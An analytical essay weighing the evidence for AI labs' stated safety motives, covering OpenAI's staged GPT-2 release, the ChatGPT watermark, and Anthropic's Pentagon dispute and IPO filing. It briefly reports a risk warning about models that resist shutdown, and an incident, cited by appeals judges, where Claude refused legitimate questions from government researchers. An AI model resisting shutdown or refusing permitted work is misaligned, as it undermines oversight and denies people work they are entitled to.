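People can write private messages out of self-interest too. Many of OpenAI's early emails became public through Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its founding mission. (A jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).) TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of The Verge's running list of exhibits, summarises two from the autumn of 2015. In October, Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would hold a "second key"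 for releasing anything dangerous. In November, he proposed writing a similar requirement into the bylaws and mentioning it in researchers' contracts. In the October exchange, Altman was also asking for $100 million from Musk, who regarded AI as possibly the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence. People who ask for money tend to stress what the donor cares about, so these emails are weaker evidence than they may seem that OpenAI's founders took dangerous releases seriously before they had any public reputation to protect.

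In a lawsuit each side can demand the other's files, which makes a damaging email hard to hide, but the public mostly sees the emails that help somebody's case. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI published some of the founders' correspondence in March 2024 in its own defence. The emails were genuine, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and it later used more of this history in a timeline to argue that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company.

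A leaked study has much of the value of a private message, because managers commission studies to help them make decisions. It ranks lower because no opposing party can demand the rest of the file, so a reporter who receives three documents out of forty sees only the three the source picked.

Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath, and companies that sell shares risk lawsuits if their filings mislead, so their statements of fact deserve some trust. Statements about motive are harder to punish, because someone would have to prove what a person was thinking. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, stresses the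 penalty Murati faced for lying, which makes it unlikely that she invented the conversation. But she now runs a competing company, she relied on memory, and perjury law does not punish an honest mistake about what Altman knew. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) illustrates the limits of such testimony without documents. After two weeks of the trial, the reporter had seen no "smoking-gun document", and the judge remarked that the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed.

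Launch announcements also date from the time, but labs write them for people they want to attract. When Musk and Altman were drafting the press release that introduced OpenAI in December 2015, Musk wrote that the release's "whole point" was "to attract top talent."

Interviews and memoirs rank last because of hindsight. By the time Altman called the early worry about GPT-2 misplaced, years of use had shown the model to be fairly harmless, and he was running a company that sold far stronger ones. His remark is weak evidence of what he or anyone else believed in 2019.

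The order depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much a lab spent or when it signed a contract should start with the securities filing.

### Statements that hurt the writer

Any of these records is stronger evidence if it damages the person who made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs credit safety in 95 of 100 announcements when safety was the real reason for a delay, and in 80 of 100 when it was not. The likelihood ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, so the announcement should hardly change anyone's mind. Now suppose that labs admit to a commercial motive in 20 of 100 cases where they had one, and in 1 of 100 where they did not. Such an admission is rare, but it is 20 times as likely when it is true. American courts use similar reasoning when they accept certain second-hand statements because a reasonable person would not have risked the resulting loss or liability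 unless the statement was true.

A statement counts as being against its author's interest only if it hurt the author when it was written. An email that embarrasses OpenAI in 2026 may not have harmed the person who sent it in 2016. A statement can also harm one interest and serve another, as Anthropic's denial that it withheld Mythos Preview because of its RSP may have done.

### GPT-2: the announcement

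OpenAI left an unusually full written record when it withheld GPT-2, and it cited a published commitment in doing so. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI released a much smaller version with a technical paper, but kept back the full model, its training data and its training code. It worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse.

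The announcement quotes the Charter's sentence about safety and security concerns reducing OpenAI's publishing, and describes GPT-2 as "potentially" an early instance. The Charter's sentence is a forecast, so OpenAI could have published the full model that day without breaking it. At most, the Charter permitted the decision to hold the model back. It may still have contributed, for example by helping cautious staff win an argument with colleagues. But the quotation is poor evidence of that, because a lab that had decided for other reasons would also have looked for a supporting passage.

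The more informative parts of the GPT-2 announcement are those that weaken OpenAI's case for withholding the model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, and claimed only that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It also described the model's failures, such as stories about fires burning under water, and reported that even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. Someone whose sole aim was to make GPT-2 sound fearsome would have left most of this out. But OpenAI hand-picked the published samples, and it ended the section on its release strategy by telling interested readers that it was hiring.

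### The later account

OpenAI released the remaining versions of GPT-2 in steps, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Its account of this schedule changed within months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, says the company adopted a "staged release" instead of publishing the full model in February. But the February announcement contains no plan to release larger versions. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and the term "staged release" first appears in an update it added in May.

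The staff may have planned the stages from the start without saying so. It seems at least as likely that they worked out the plan after seeing the reaction, and then described the whole episode in terms of it. Neither would be dishonest, but the February post is a better guide to what OpenAI intended in February than even a careful report written by insiders later that year.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model. That month, two graduate students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, neither had a background in language modelling. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also meant to publish a replica, but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

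Once a replica was public, holding back the original did very little to protect people. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the results. OpenAI still waited until November to release the full model. It explained that others had published larger models since August, but that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

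This explanation is believable because a more flattering one was available. It implies that for the last two or three months, GPT-2's danger was no longer the main reason for withholding it. It also fits the word "experiment", used in February, which suggests that OpenAI wanted from the start to set an example for other labs. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the autumn delay well, because by then OpenAI had little left to hide.

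The research OpenAI did between releases doesn't seem to have decided the timing either. In August it reported that 72% of readers in one group had found articles by GPT-2 credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. It wrote that such findings made it more cautious, and announced the next model's release in the same post. By November, partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. It released the full model anyway, because it had found no strong evidence of misuse and readers found it only slightly more credible than the version already available.

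### The charge of publicity-seeking

Critics quickly accused OpenAI of withholding the full GPT-2 model to create hype, a charge that a former OpenAI intern discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published arguments on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* mocked the announcement as the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source", while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. One day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

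These commentators were writing at the time but had no access to OpenAI's internal discussions, so their articles are evidence of how the decision looked from outside. But the former intern had searched a dialogue system's output for a single plausible sentence in late 2016, and was therefore "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. If the model shocked someone with that background, it could well have alarmed OpenAI's staff too.

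The exhibits in Musk v. Altman are evidence that OpenAI had a financial motive for seeking publicity. In August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the terms on which OpenAI would take money from investors. In December Musk told him that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately", and Altman replied that it had a good path to the capital but was moving too slowly. In March 2019, about a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI announced a new company that capped investors' profits. An organisation trying to raise money would welcome headlines about a model too dangerous to release. But OpenAI would have been raising money whatever it did with GPT-2, and it could also have made headlines by giving away a language model that beat previous records.

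Solaiman and colleagues recorded one finding that counts mildly against a deliberate publicity stunt. They monitored online forums for people planning to misuse GPT-2 and concluded that media attention after the announcement had prompted the discussion there, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's staff were admitting in print that the publicity had attracted the people they feared, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if they had sought that publicity.

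### The email of January 2016

The most useful document for understanding GPT-2 is an exchange of messages from three years earlier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had complained to Musk about OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-sourcing AI, which he called "actually very dangerous". Musk forwarded the message to Altman and to Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He thought it would be fine not to share the science, but that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

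Sutskever sent the email to colleagues more than two years before the Charter, and he later co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. So nobody at OpenAI had to invent the idea of becoming less open in February 2019 to excuse a publicity stunt. The email makes OpenAI's caution look more sincere, but it also weakens the case that the Charter caused the restraint. The same conviction could have led to both the Charter's sentence and the decision on GPT-2, in which case OpenAI would have withheld the model even without the Charter.

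The remark about recruitment deserves attention because it was unflattering. OpenAI publicly presented openness as part of its mission, while Sutskever privately defended it partly as a way to hire people. If OpenAI had been open partly out of self-interest, it might later become closed for the same reason. The email has limits as evidence about GPT-2 because Sutskever was thinking about the approach of very powerful AI, while the worry in 2019 was mostly about spam and fake news.

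A catalogue of trial exhibits on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, lists the email as a defence exhibit. OpenAI's lawyers presumably chose it because it shows Musk agreeing to less openness. That doesn't change what Sutskever meant in 2016, but the founders may have written other emails on the subject that helped neither side's case.

### What missing records can show

None of the exhibits The Verge had summarised by 1 May 2026 concerns the GPT-2 decision. The titles of 27 defence exhibits in the Hugging Face catalogue do not mention it either.

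GPT-2's absence from the exhibit lists is weak evidence of anything. Both lists cover only part of what the two sides produced at trial. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and neither side needed the GPT-2 papers to argue that. Musk's complaint about closed models concerned the later GPT-3, which OpenAI had licensed exclusively to Microsoft. The exhibits would probably omit GPT-2 whether the staff had worried about the danger or planned the whole thing as marketing, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Records can also be missing because people settle things in conversation, delete messages, or consult lawyers whose advice a court cannot normally make them disclose.

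A missing record means more when someone had a duty to create it. Suppose Tern's policy requires a signed report from the outside team before any release. If Tern releases T4 and cannot produce the report when a court demands it, the test probably never took place.

For GPT-2, we are missing OpenAI's internal messages from the weeks before 14 February 2019. They might show that a researcher argued for full release and lost to a colleague who cited the Charter, or that someone in communications suggested withholding the model. Without those messages, it is reasonable to believe that OpenAI was sincerely worried and wanted to set an example, and that it would probably have withheld the model even if the Charter had not existed. How much the prospect of publicity mattered is unknown.

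### GPT-4's missing details and ChatGPT's watermark

By March 2023 OpenAI was giving a commercial reason for secrecy. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-4, so it was withholding only the details of how the model was built.

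OpenAI's mention of competition deserves more trust than its mention of safety. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit that promised to share its research, and critics often mocked its name, so mentioning competition hurt its reputation in a way that mentioning safety did not. Sutskever told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. Interviews are usually weak evidence, but he gave this one within days of the launch, and his answer favored the less flattering explanation. Competition alone would probably have been enough for OpenAI to keep the details secret. We can't tell from these statements whether safety alone would have been enough.

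The commercial reason for withholding ChatGPT's watermark came out through a leak. OpenAI had developed a method that makes ChatGPT choose its words in a faint statistical pattern, which readers would not notice but a detector could recognise. Teachers could have used it to catch students who handed in essays written by the chatbot. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year, and that internal documents put its accuracy at 99.9% when it had enough text. OpenAI replied that it was still weighing the risks, including that cheats might get round the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect people who are not native English speakers.

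The Journal had also learned of a survey in which nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users told OpenAI that the watermark would put them off. OpenAI ran the survey for its own use and had no reason to want the results published, so it is good evidence that the company knew a watermark could drive customers away. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI held the tool back, because managers can read a survey and still decide on other grounds. The public reasons may also have been true, since a watermark is of limited use if cheats can remove it by having another program reword the text. But outsiders had little besides OpenAI's own explanation until the leak revealed a commercial motive strong enough to explain the delay by itself.

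### What Anthropic tells investors

A company must file a registration statement before it sells shares to the American public. If the statement contains a materially false or misleading claim, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The company therefore has good reason to report past events accurately. It also has good reason to warn about everything that might go wrong, since shareholders rarely sue over a warning that proved unnecessary.

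The filing Anthropic made on 26 October 2026 follows this pattern. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings about hackers, lawsuits, uninsurable disasters and models that resist being shut down. The same list includes a warning that safety assessments may lead Anthropic to delay or withhold a model. This warning protects the company if a delay hurts the share price, and Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted it there even if the managers never intended to delay anything. Anthropic also discloses in the filing that it delayed a training run in the past, which is better evidence because it is a claim about something that has already happened.

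In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a detailed reading that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to "pay real costs for safety", because Anthropic wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic presents itself to the public as a lab that makes sacrifices and to investors as a business that makes few. Each description suits its audience, so neither settles what Anthropic would do. A plain statement to investors that the company would give up revenue for safety would be stronger evidence than the same statement in a blog post, because investors might pay less for the shares.

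Anthropic comes closest to such a statement on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty permits a costly delay but does not require one. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* emphasizes another passage, in which Anthropic says it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve this purpose. That is ordinary legal caution and shouldn't count as a retreat.

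Evidence is strongest where Anthropic tells investors and the public the same thing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will slow frontier model development only if the rest of the industry does too. Dario Amodei took the same position in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was accepting the evaluators. The version of the RSP in force since July also makes Anthropic's duty to delay depend on its competitors. A reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic means this, since it has said so both to investors, who might welcome it, and to a public that might have hoped for more.

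According to CBS News, Anthropic acknowledges in a risk factor that new models could arrive so quickly that it may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. Under the original 2023 RSP, not having enough time for safeguards was a reason to pause. Lawyers may have added the warning as a precaution, and it does not show that Anthropic plans to release untested models. But the 2023 promise should have ruled out the situation it describes, and the warning is consistent with the narrower policy that replaced that promise.

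The filing's facts about control are also reliable, because they have legal force. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders will be able to complain, sue or sell, but not outvote the founders. If Anthropic drops a safety delay after listing because of the expense, it will have trouble blaming a shareholder vote.

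## Counting what the restraint cost

Any lab can say it would give up money for a principle, but the claim is more believable once the lab has done so. The cost figures that labs and newspapers quote, however, usually leave out what the lab gained by holding back and what its managers expected to lose when they decided.

### Why cost is evidence

The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in 1973 using job applicants. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant has reason to claim to be able. Spence showed that a degree can solve this problem even if students learn nothing useful from it, as long as less able students find it harder to earn. Able students then earn the degree, the others decide it isn't worth the effort, and employers can tell them apart. This wouldn't work if both groups found the degree equally hard to earn.

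The political scientist James Fearon later applied similar reasoning to governments in a crisis, which all have reason to say they would fight. A government can sink costs by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not war follows. It can also tie its hands with a public threat that would humiliate its leaders if they backed down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains that less determined actors care less about the issue, so they won't make the sacrifice.

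The same reasoning works for labs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer wants Tern to drop a rule from its usage policy. Managers who believe in the rule would give up to $150 million to keep it, while managers who only want to look principled would give up to $30 million, the value to them of the good press. If the contract is worth $10 million, both would refuse it, so we can't tell them apart by the refusal. If it is worth $100 million, only the believers would refuse. Giving up a sum is therefore evidence of principle only if the sum exceeds what looking principled was worth.

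Experiments suggest that people discount small sacrifices. Kai Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), found that high costs made a sender more credible, while low costs helped with only one of the four kinds of signal he tested. Even large costs don't always persuade. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Quek randomly gave some participants more reason to stand firm. Those participants were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents did not give way as the senders had expected.

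Even a persuasive cost shows only that the managers cared about something more than the money. Evidence that they cared about the written rule has to come from its text and the internal documents.

### Four kinds of cost

Quek's four mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

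- **Tied hands:** the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A lab that publicly promises to test its models before release pays nothing on the day, but looks bad if it skips a test.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at the start and cannot get the money back. A lab might build an expensive testing facility, for instance.
- **Installment costs:** the sender commits itself to a series of future payments. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has promised to admit would cost it staff time and some secrecy every month. (The CSET authors also put Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model in this class.)
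- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays at the start but can earn the money back through its later conduct. Research into models whose workings people can inspect is expensive now, but may pay off if the lab goes on to sell such models to cautious customers.

A usage policy commits a lab to refusing certain uses of its models. This costs the lab little until a customer asks for one of those uses, which may be years later, and the lab can weaken the policy by editing the text. If it refuses the customer instead, it loses that business.

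CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Unintentional signals are useful for inferring a lab's motives, because an act that nobody meant as a message is less likely to be for show.

### The ledger

We can estimate what a lab gave up on balance by adding up the revenue it expected to forgo, the legal and political damage, and the time it expected to lose. We then subtract the customers, recruits and reputation it expected to gain, and the costs it expected to avoid by holding back, such as lawsuits over a faulty product.

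Each entry is an expectation because managers can act only on what they foresee. Suppose Tern turns down a $50 million contract, and its managers think there is a one in ten chance that the refusal will become famous and bring in $80 million from new customers. Their expected loss is $42 million. If the refusal does become famous, Tern ends up $30 million better off, and people will say that refusing was good business. The managers still made a sacrifice, because they expected to lose money when they refused.

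Suppose the managers had a poll putting the chance of fame at nine in ten. They would have expected to gain $22 million by refusing the contract, so a lab with no scruples would have refused it too. Tern's accounts at the end of the year would look the same in both cases, but a dated forecast could distinguish the cases.

Restraint can be both costly and profitable. The decision may have been likely to lose money but happened to make some, or the lab may have lost money in one market and gained it in another. Estimates made afterward may also be biased, since a company has an incentive to make its losses look large when it is suing and small when it is selling shares.

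### Two limits on military use

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a good case for counting costs because court filings include figures for many of them. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department was looser than its commercial policy, and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing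 them and could not see how the department used the model.

For two years the limits caused no trouble. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

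On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He would also stop Anthropic from working with any other agency or anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

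Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March.

The order of events helps Anthropic's case. The company wrote the limits long before it could win admiration for defending them, and it knew the threatened penalty when it refused.

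It is less clear from the sequence whether the written policy caused the refusal. Anthropic gave up other restrictions in the same policy under the same pressure, so being in the policy wasn't enough to save a rule. The managers must have had another reason to keep these two. Anthropic told the court that removing them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which suggests that it might have refused such uses even without a written rule.

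The written policy probably still affected the form the dispute took, and the dispute might not have taken that form without it. Because the limits were already in the contract, Anthropic only had to refuse a change. Without them, it would have had to ask the military to give up powers it already had, which is harder.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and its chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, estimated the damage in sworn statements. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their figures, and the table combines them with the other entries in the ledger.

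| Entry | What is known | Could Anthropic foresee it on 26 February? |
|---|---|---|
| Department contracts | More than $150 million a year in existing and expected work | Yes, Hegseth had threatened it |
| All public sector work | More than $500 million in annual recurring revenue expected in 2026 | Yes, the threat covered other agencies |
| Defence contractors and similar clients | 50% to 100% of revenue from this group | Yes, the threat covered the department's affiliates |
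| Other business customers | Disrupted talks worth about $180 million; a $15 million contract paused; another cut from $10 million to $5 million | In part |
| Lawsuits and managers' time | Two cases, still running in November; no sum | In part |
| Less: new customers | A surge in sign-ups; no sum | Uncertain |
| Less: recruits and reputation | Public support from staff at other AI companies; no sum | In part |
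| Less: costs avoided | Blame for a lethal error; anger among its own staff | Yes |

These sums are small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The contract was capped at $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year. In February Anthropic stated a run rate (its current pace of sales projected over a year) of $14 billion, so the contract was worth at most about 0.7% of its sales. Ramasamy's figure of $150 million comes to about 1%, and the whole public sector business to about 4%.

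Rao's overall estimate was much larger. He said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been more than a fifth of the February run rate. In April Anthropic stated a run rate of over $30 billion. The increase over those two months was more than 100 times the $150 million a year that Ramasamy expected the company to lose from the department.

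Nobody at Anthropic could count on that growth on 26 February. They were facing Hegseth's threat, which on its broadest reading reached well beyond the military's own purchases. Many of the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and data centres also sell to the Pentagon. If they had all obeyed a ban on doing business with Anthropic, Anthropic would have struggled to operate at all. That was presumably unlikely, but even a small chance of it adds a large amount to the expected cost of the restraint.

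Rao's estimate is probably on the high side. Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win an injunction, so it had reason to stress the worst case, even under oath. The appeals judges who refused to suspend the designation in April described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

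Rao's estimate described what would follow if the measures stayed in force, but Lin suspended the ones before her court on 26 March, so nobody can check it against what happened. It is also unclear whether the original contracts were cancelled. The Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled them, while government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

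### The customers who came

The refusal also brought Anthropic customers. Within days Claude's phone app topped Apple's American chart of free apps, and Anthropic said sign-ups were breaking records. About 625,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would replace $150 million a year. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its new subscribers joined because of the dispute.

Sales were climbing steeply before the refusal, so it doesn't explain the whole rise in the run rate. Ramasamy told the court that the run rate from public sector customers quadrupled between December and January, when the quarrel was still mostly private.

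Investors don't seem to have been put off either, although Rao had warned that the measures could undermine their confidence and make raising money more expensive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Government lawyers had argued in the summer that Anthropic's rising valuation showed how little it had suffered, but Lin replied that this reflected her injunction. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still warns investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the litigation ends.

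The managers could have foreseen some of the goodwill, but they probably didn't expect phone subscriptions to outweigh a ban covering every agency and military contractor.

### The government's case

The government says it was protecting itself from an unreliable supplier. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the simplest version of this argument on CNBC on 20 November, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) records. He said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, and that weapons developers make up the military's supply chain. His description of the terms is broader than the two limits in Lin's order.

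A company may have good reasons to refuse certain work and still not be a safe supplier for an army. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a vendor may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

This argument persuaded two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit appeals court. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they relied on evidence of two incidents. In one, Claude turned down questions from researchers who worked for a government agency. In the other, Anthropic told the government that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The two judges thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to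 cooperate during a battle, and held that the law didn't require bad intent on Anthropic's part.

Lin considered the same incidents minor. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

The disagreement affects how to count the losses because it decides what Anthropic was penalised for. If the appeals court is right, exclusion is an ordinary consequence of selling a restricted product to an army. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Using the Supreme Court's reasoning in Doyle's case, she asked whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and held that it had not shown this. On her findings, a quiet refusal would have lost Anthropic the department's business,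 and much of the remaining damage came from arguing in public.

That would mean the refusal itself did Anthropic less damage than the headlines suggested. But Hegseth had tied the designation to Anthropic's answer on the contract, so from the managers' point of view on 26 February, the whole penalty was a consequence of refusing.

### Where the litigation stands

Both rulings are in force because the government made the designation under two laws. In August Lin struck down the designation under one of them, along with the wider federal ban. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

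The department can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain, and contractors that rely on Anthropic's models for federal work face legal risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, since any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation.

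On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The political harm from the refusal is still growing, so an estimate made now will differ from one made later.

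### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics can point to the 0.7%. A company growing as fast as Anthropic could lose the contract with little financial harm, and it gained weeks of admiring coverage. Officials questioned its motives at the time. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo of 2 March that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its own public relations.

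Anthropic's managers may also have doubted that the government would carry out its threats, which contradicted each other. Hegseth proposed to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, and told Amodei that they were "very close". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so he may have expected to lose the contract and little else. If so, the expected cost was much nearer to $100 million a year than to Rao's billions.

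The limit on autonomous weapons also has a readiness motive. Anthropic told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. A company that sold it for that use anyway could expect much of the blame when something went wrong. Unreliability is a good reason to refuse, but it would no longer apply once the model improved enough. The surveillance limit rests mostly on Anthropic's view that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, which is a more durable reason.

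Accepting would also have harmed Anthropic's relations with its own staff. Google employees had rebelled in 2018 over the company's work on drone footage, and 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief criticising the government's treatment of Anthropic. Anthropic recruits from the same pool of workers, and many of its staff may have joined because of its principles.

These points weaken the evidence but do not remove it. If only the contract had been at stake, the sceptics would be right that a refusal proves little, because good publicity could easily be worth more than 0.7% of sales. The evidence for sincerity depends on the wider threat and on how seriously Anthropic's managers took it. Board papers or messages from 24 to 26 February would show how seriously they took it, but these are not public. On balance, the refusal is fairly strong evidence that the managers cared about these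 two limits, since they could have kept most of the publicity by signing a compromise and announcing it as a victory. It is weaker evidence that they kept to the limits because of the written policy.

### Chinese-owned firms

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that were more than half owned by firms from China or other countries where it does not offer its services, wherever those subsidiaries were based. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million.

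Both figures are the company's own, and it gave no breakdown. If they are right, the ban was a larger sacrifice relative to sales than the Pentagon contract. Anthropic put its revenue run rate at over $5 billion in August 2025, so $200 million would have been about 4% of it.

The ban is nevertheless weaker evidence of commitment-driven restraint, because other motives explain it so well. Anthropic was campaigning for tighter export controls on chips for China, and selling to Chinese-owned subsidiaries would have made that position awkward. It also had a commercial interest, which it partly acknowledged, in stopping Chinese developers from using Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation. Being seen to take a hard line on China could also win favour in Washington. Anthropic used this point when it sued the government in March, claiming in its complaint that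 it had gone to great lengths to keep adversaries from using its technology, as JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports.

The rule was also new. Anthropic's terms already barred customers inside China, and the change closed a gap in that policy, but nothing in the older text obliged the company to close it. The managers appear to have acted on a view about national security, helped by commercial interests that favored the same decision.

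### Can a rich firm buy a reputation?

One objection is that a rich enough company can treat lost sales as advertising. Anthropic sells to banks and other businesses that need to trust it with sensitive work. If a reputation for integrity brings in billions, giving up $100 million a year to strengthen it makes commercial sense, and a lab with no principles would do the same. The problem grows as labs grow, because their reputation becomes more valuable and the lost sales matter less.

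This is right about small sums, so the standard should rise with the company's size. Giving up a $10 million contract could be serious evidence about a start-up but no evidence about a firm with annualized revenue of $30 billion. Observers should be especially wary when the lab itself chooses the sacrifice, estimates its cost and announces it.

But wealth wouldn't protect a lab from a ban that reached its suppliers, which would hurt a large company at least as much as a small one. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out. Companies don't usually seek that sort of attention as marketing. Anyone who thinks the refusal was advertising has to believe that Anthropic either didn't take Hegseth's threats seriously or was remarkably reckless.

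A lab that earns a reputation through restraint also has to keep showing restraint to preserve it. Customers who chose Anthropic because it kept its limits may leave if it drops them, so the company has more reason to keep those limits than it did before. The lab's motive matters less than it first seems to someone who only wants to predict what it will do, because a lab protecting a valuable reputation will behave much like a principled one.

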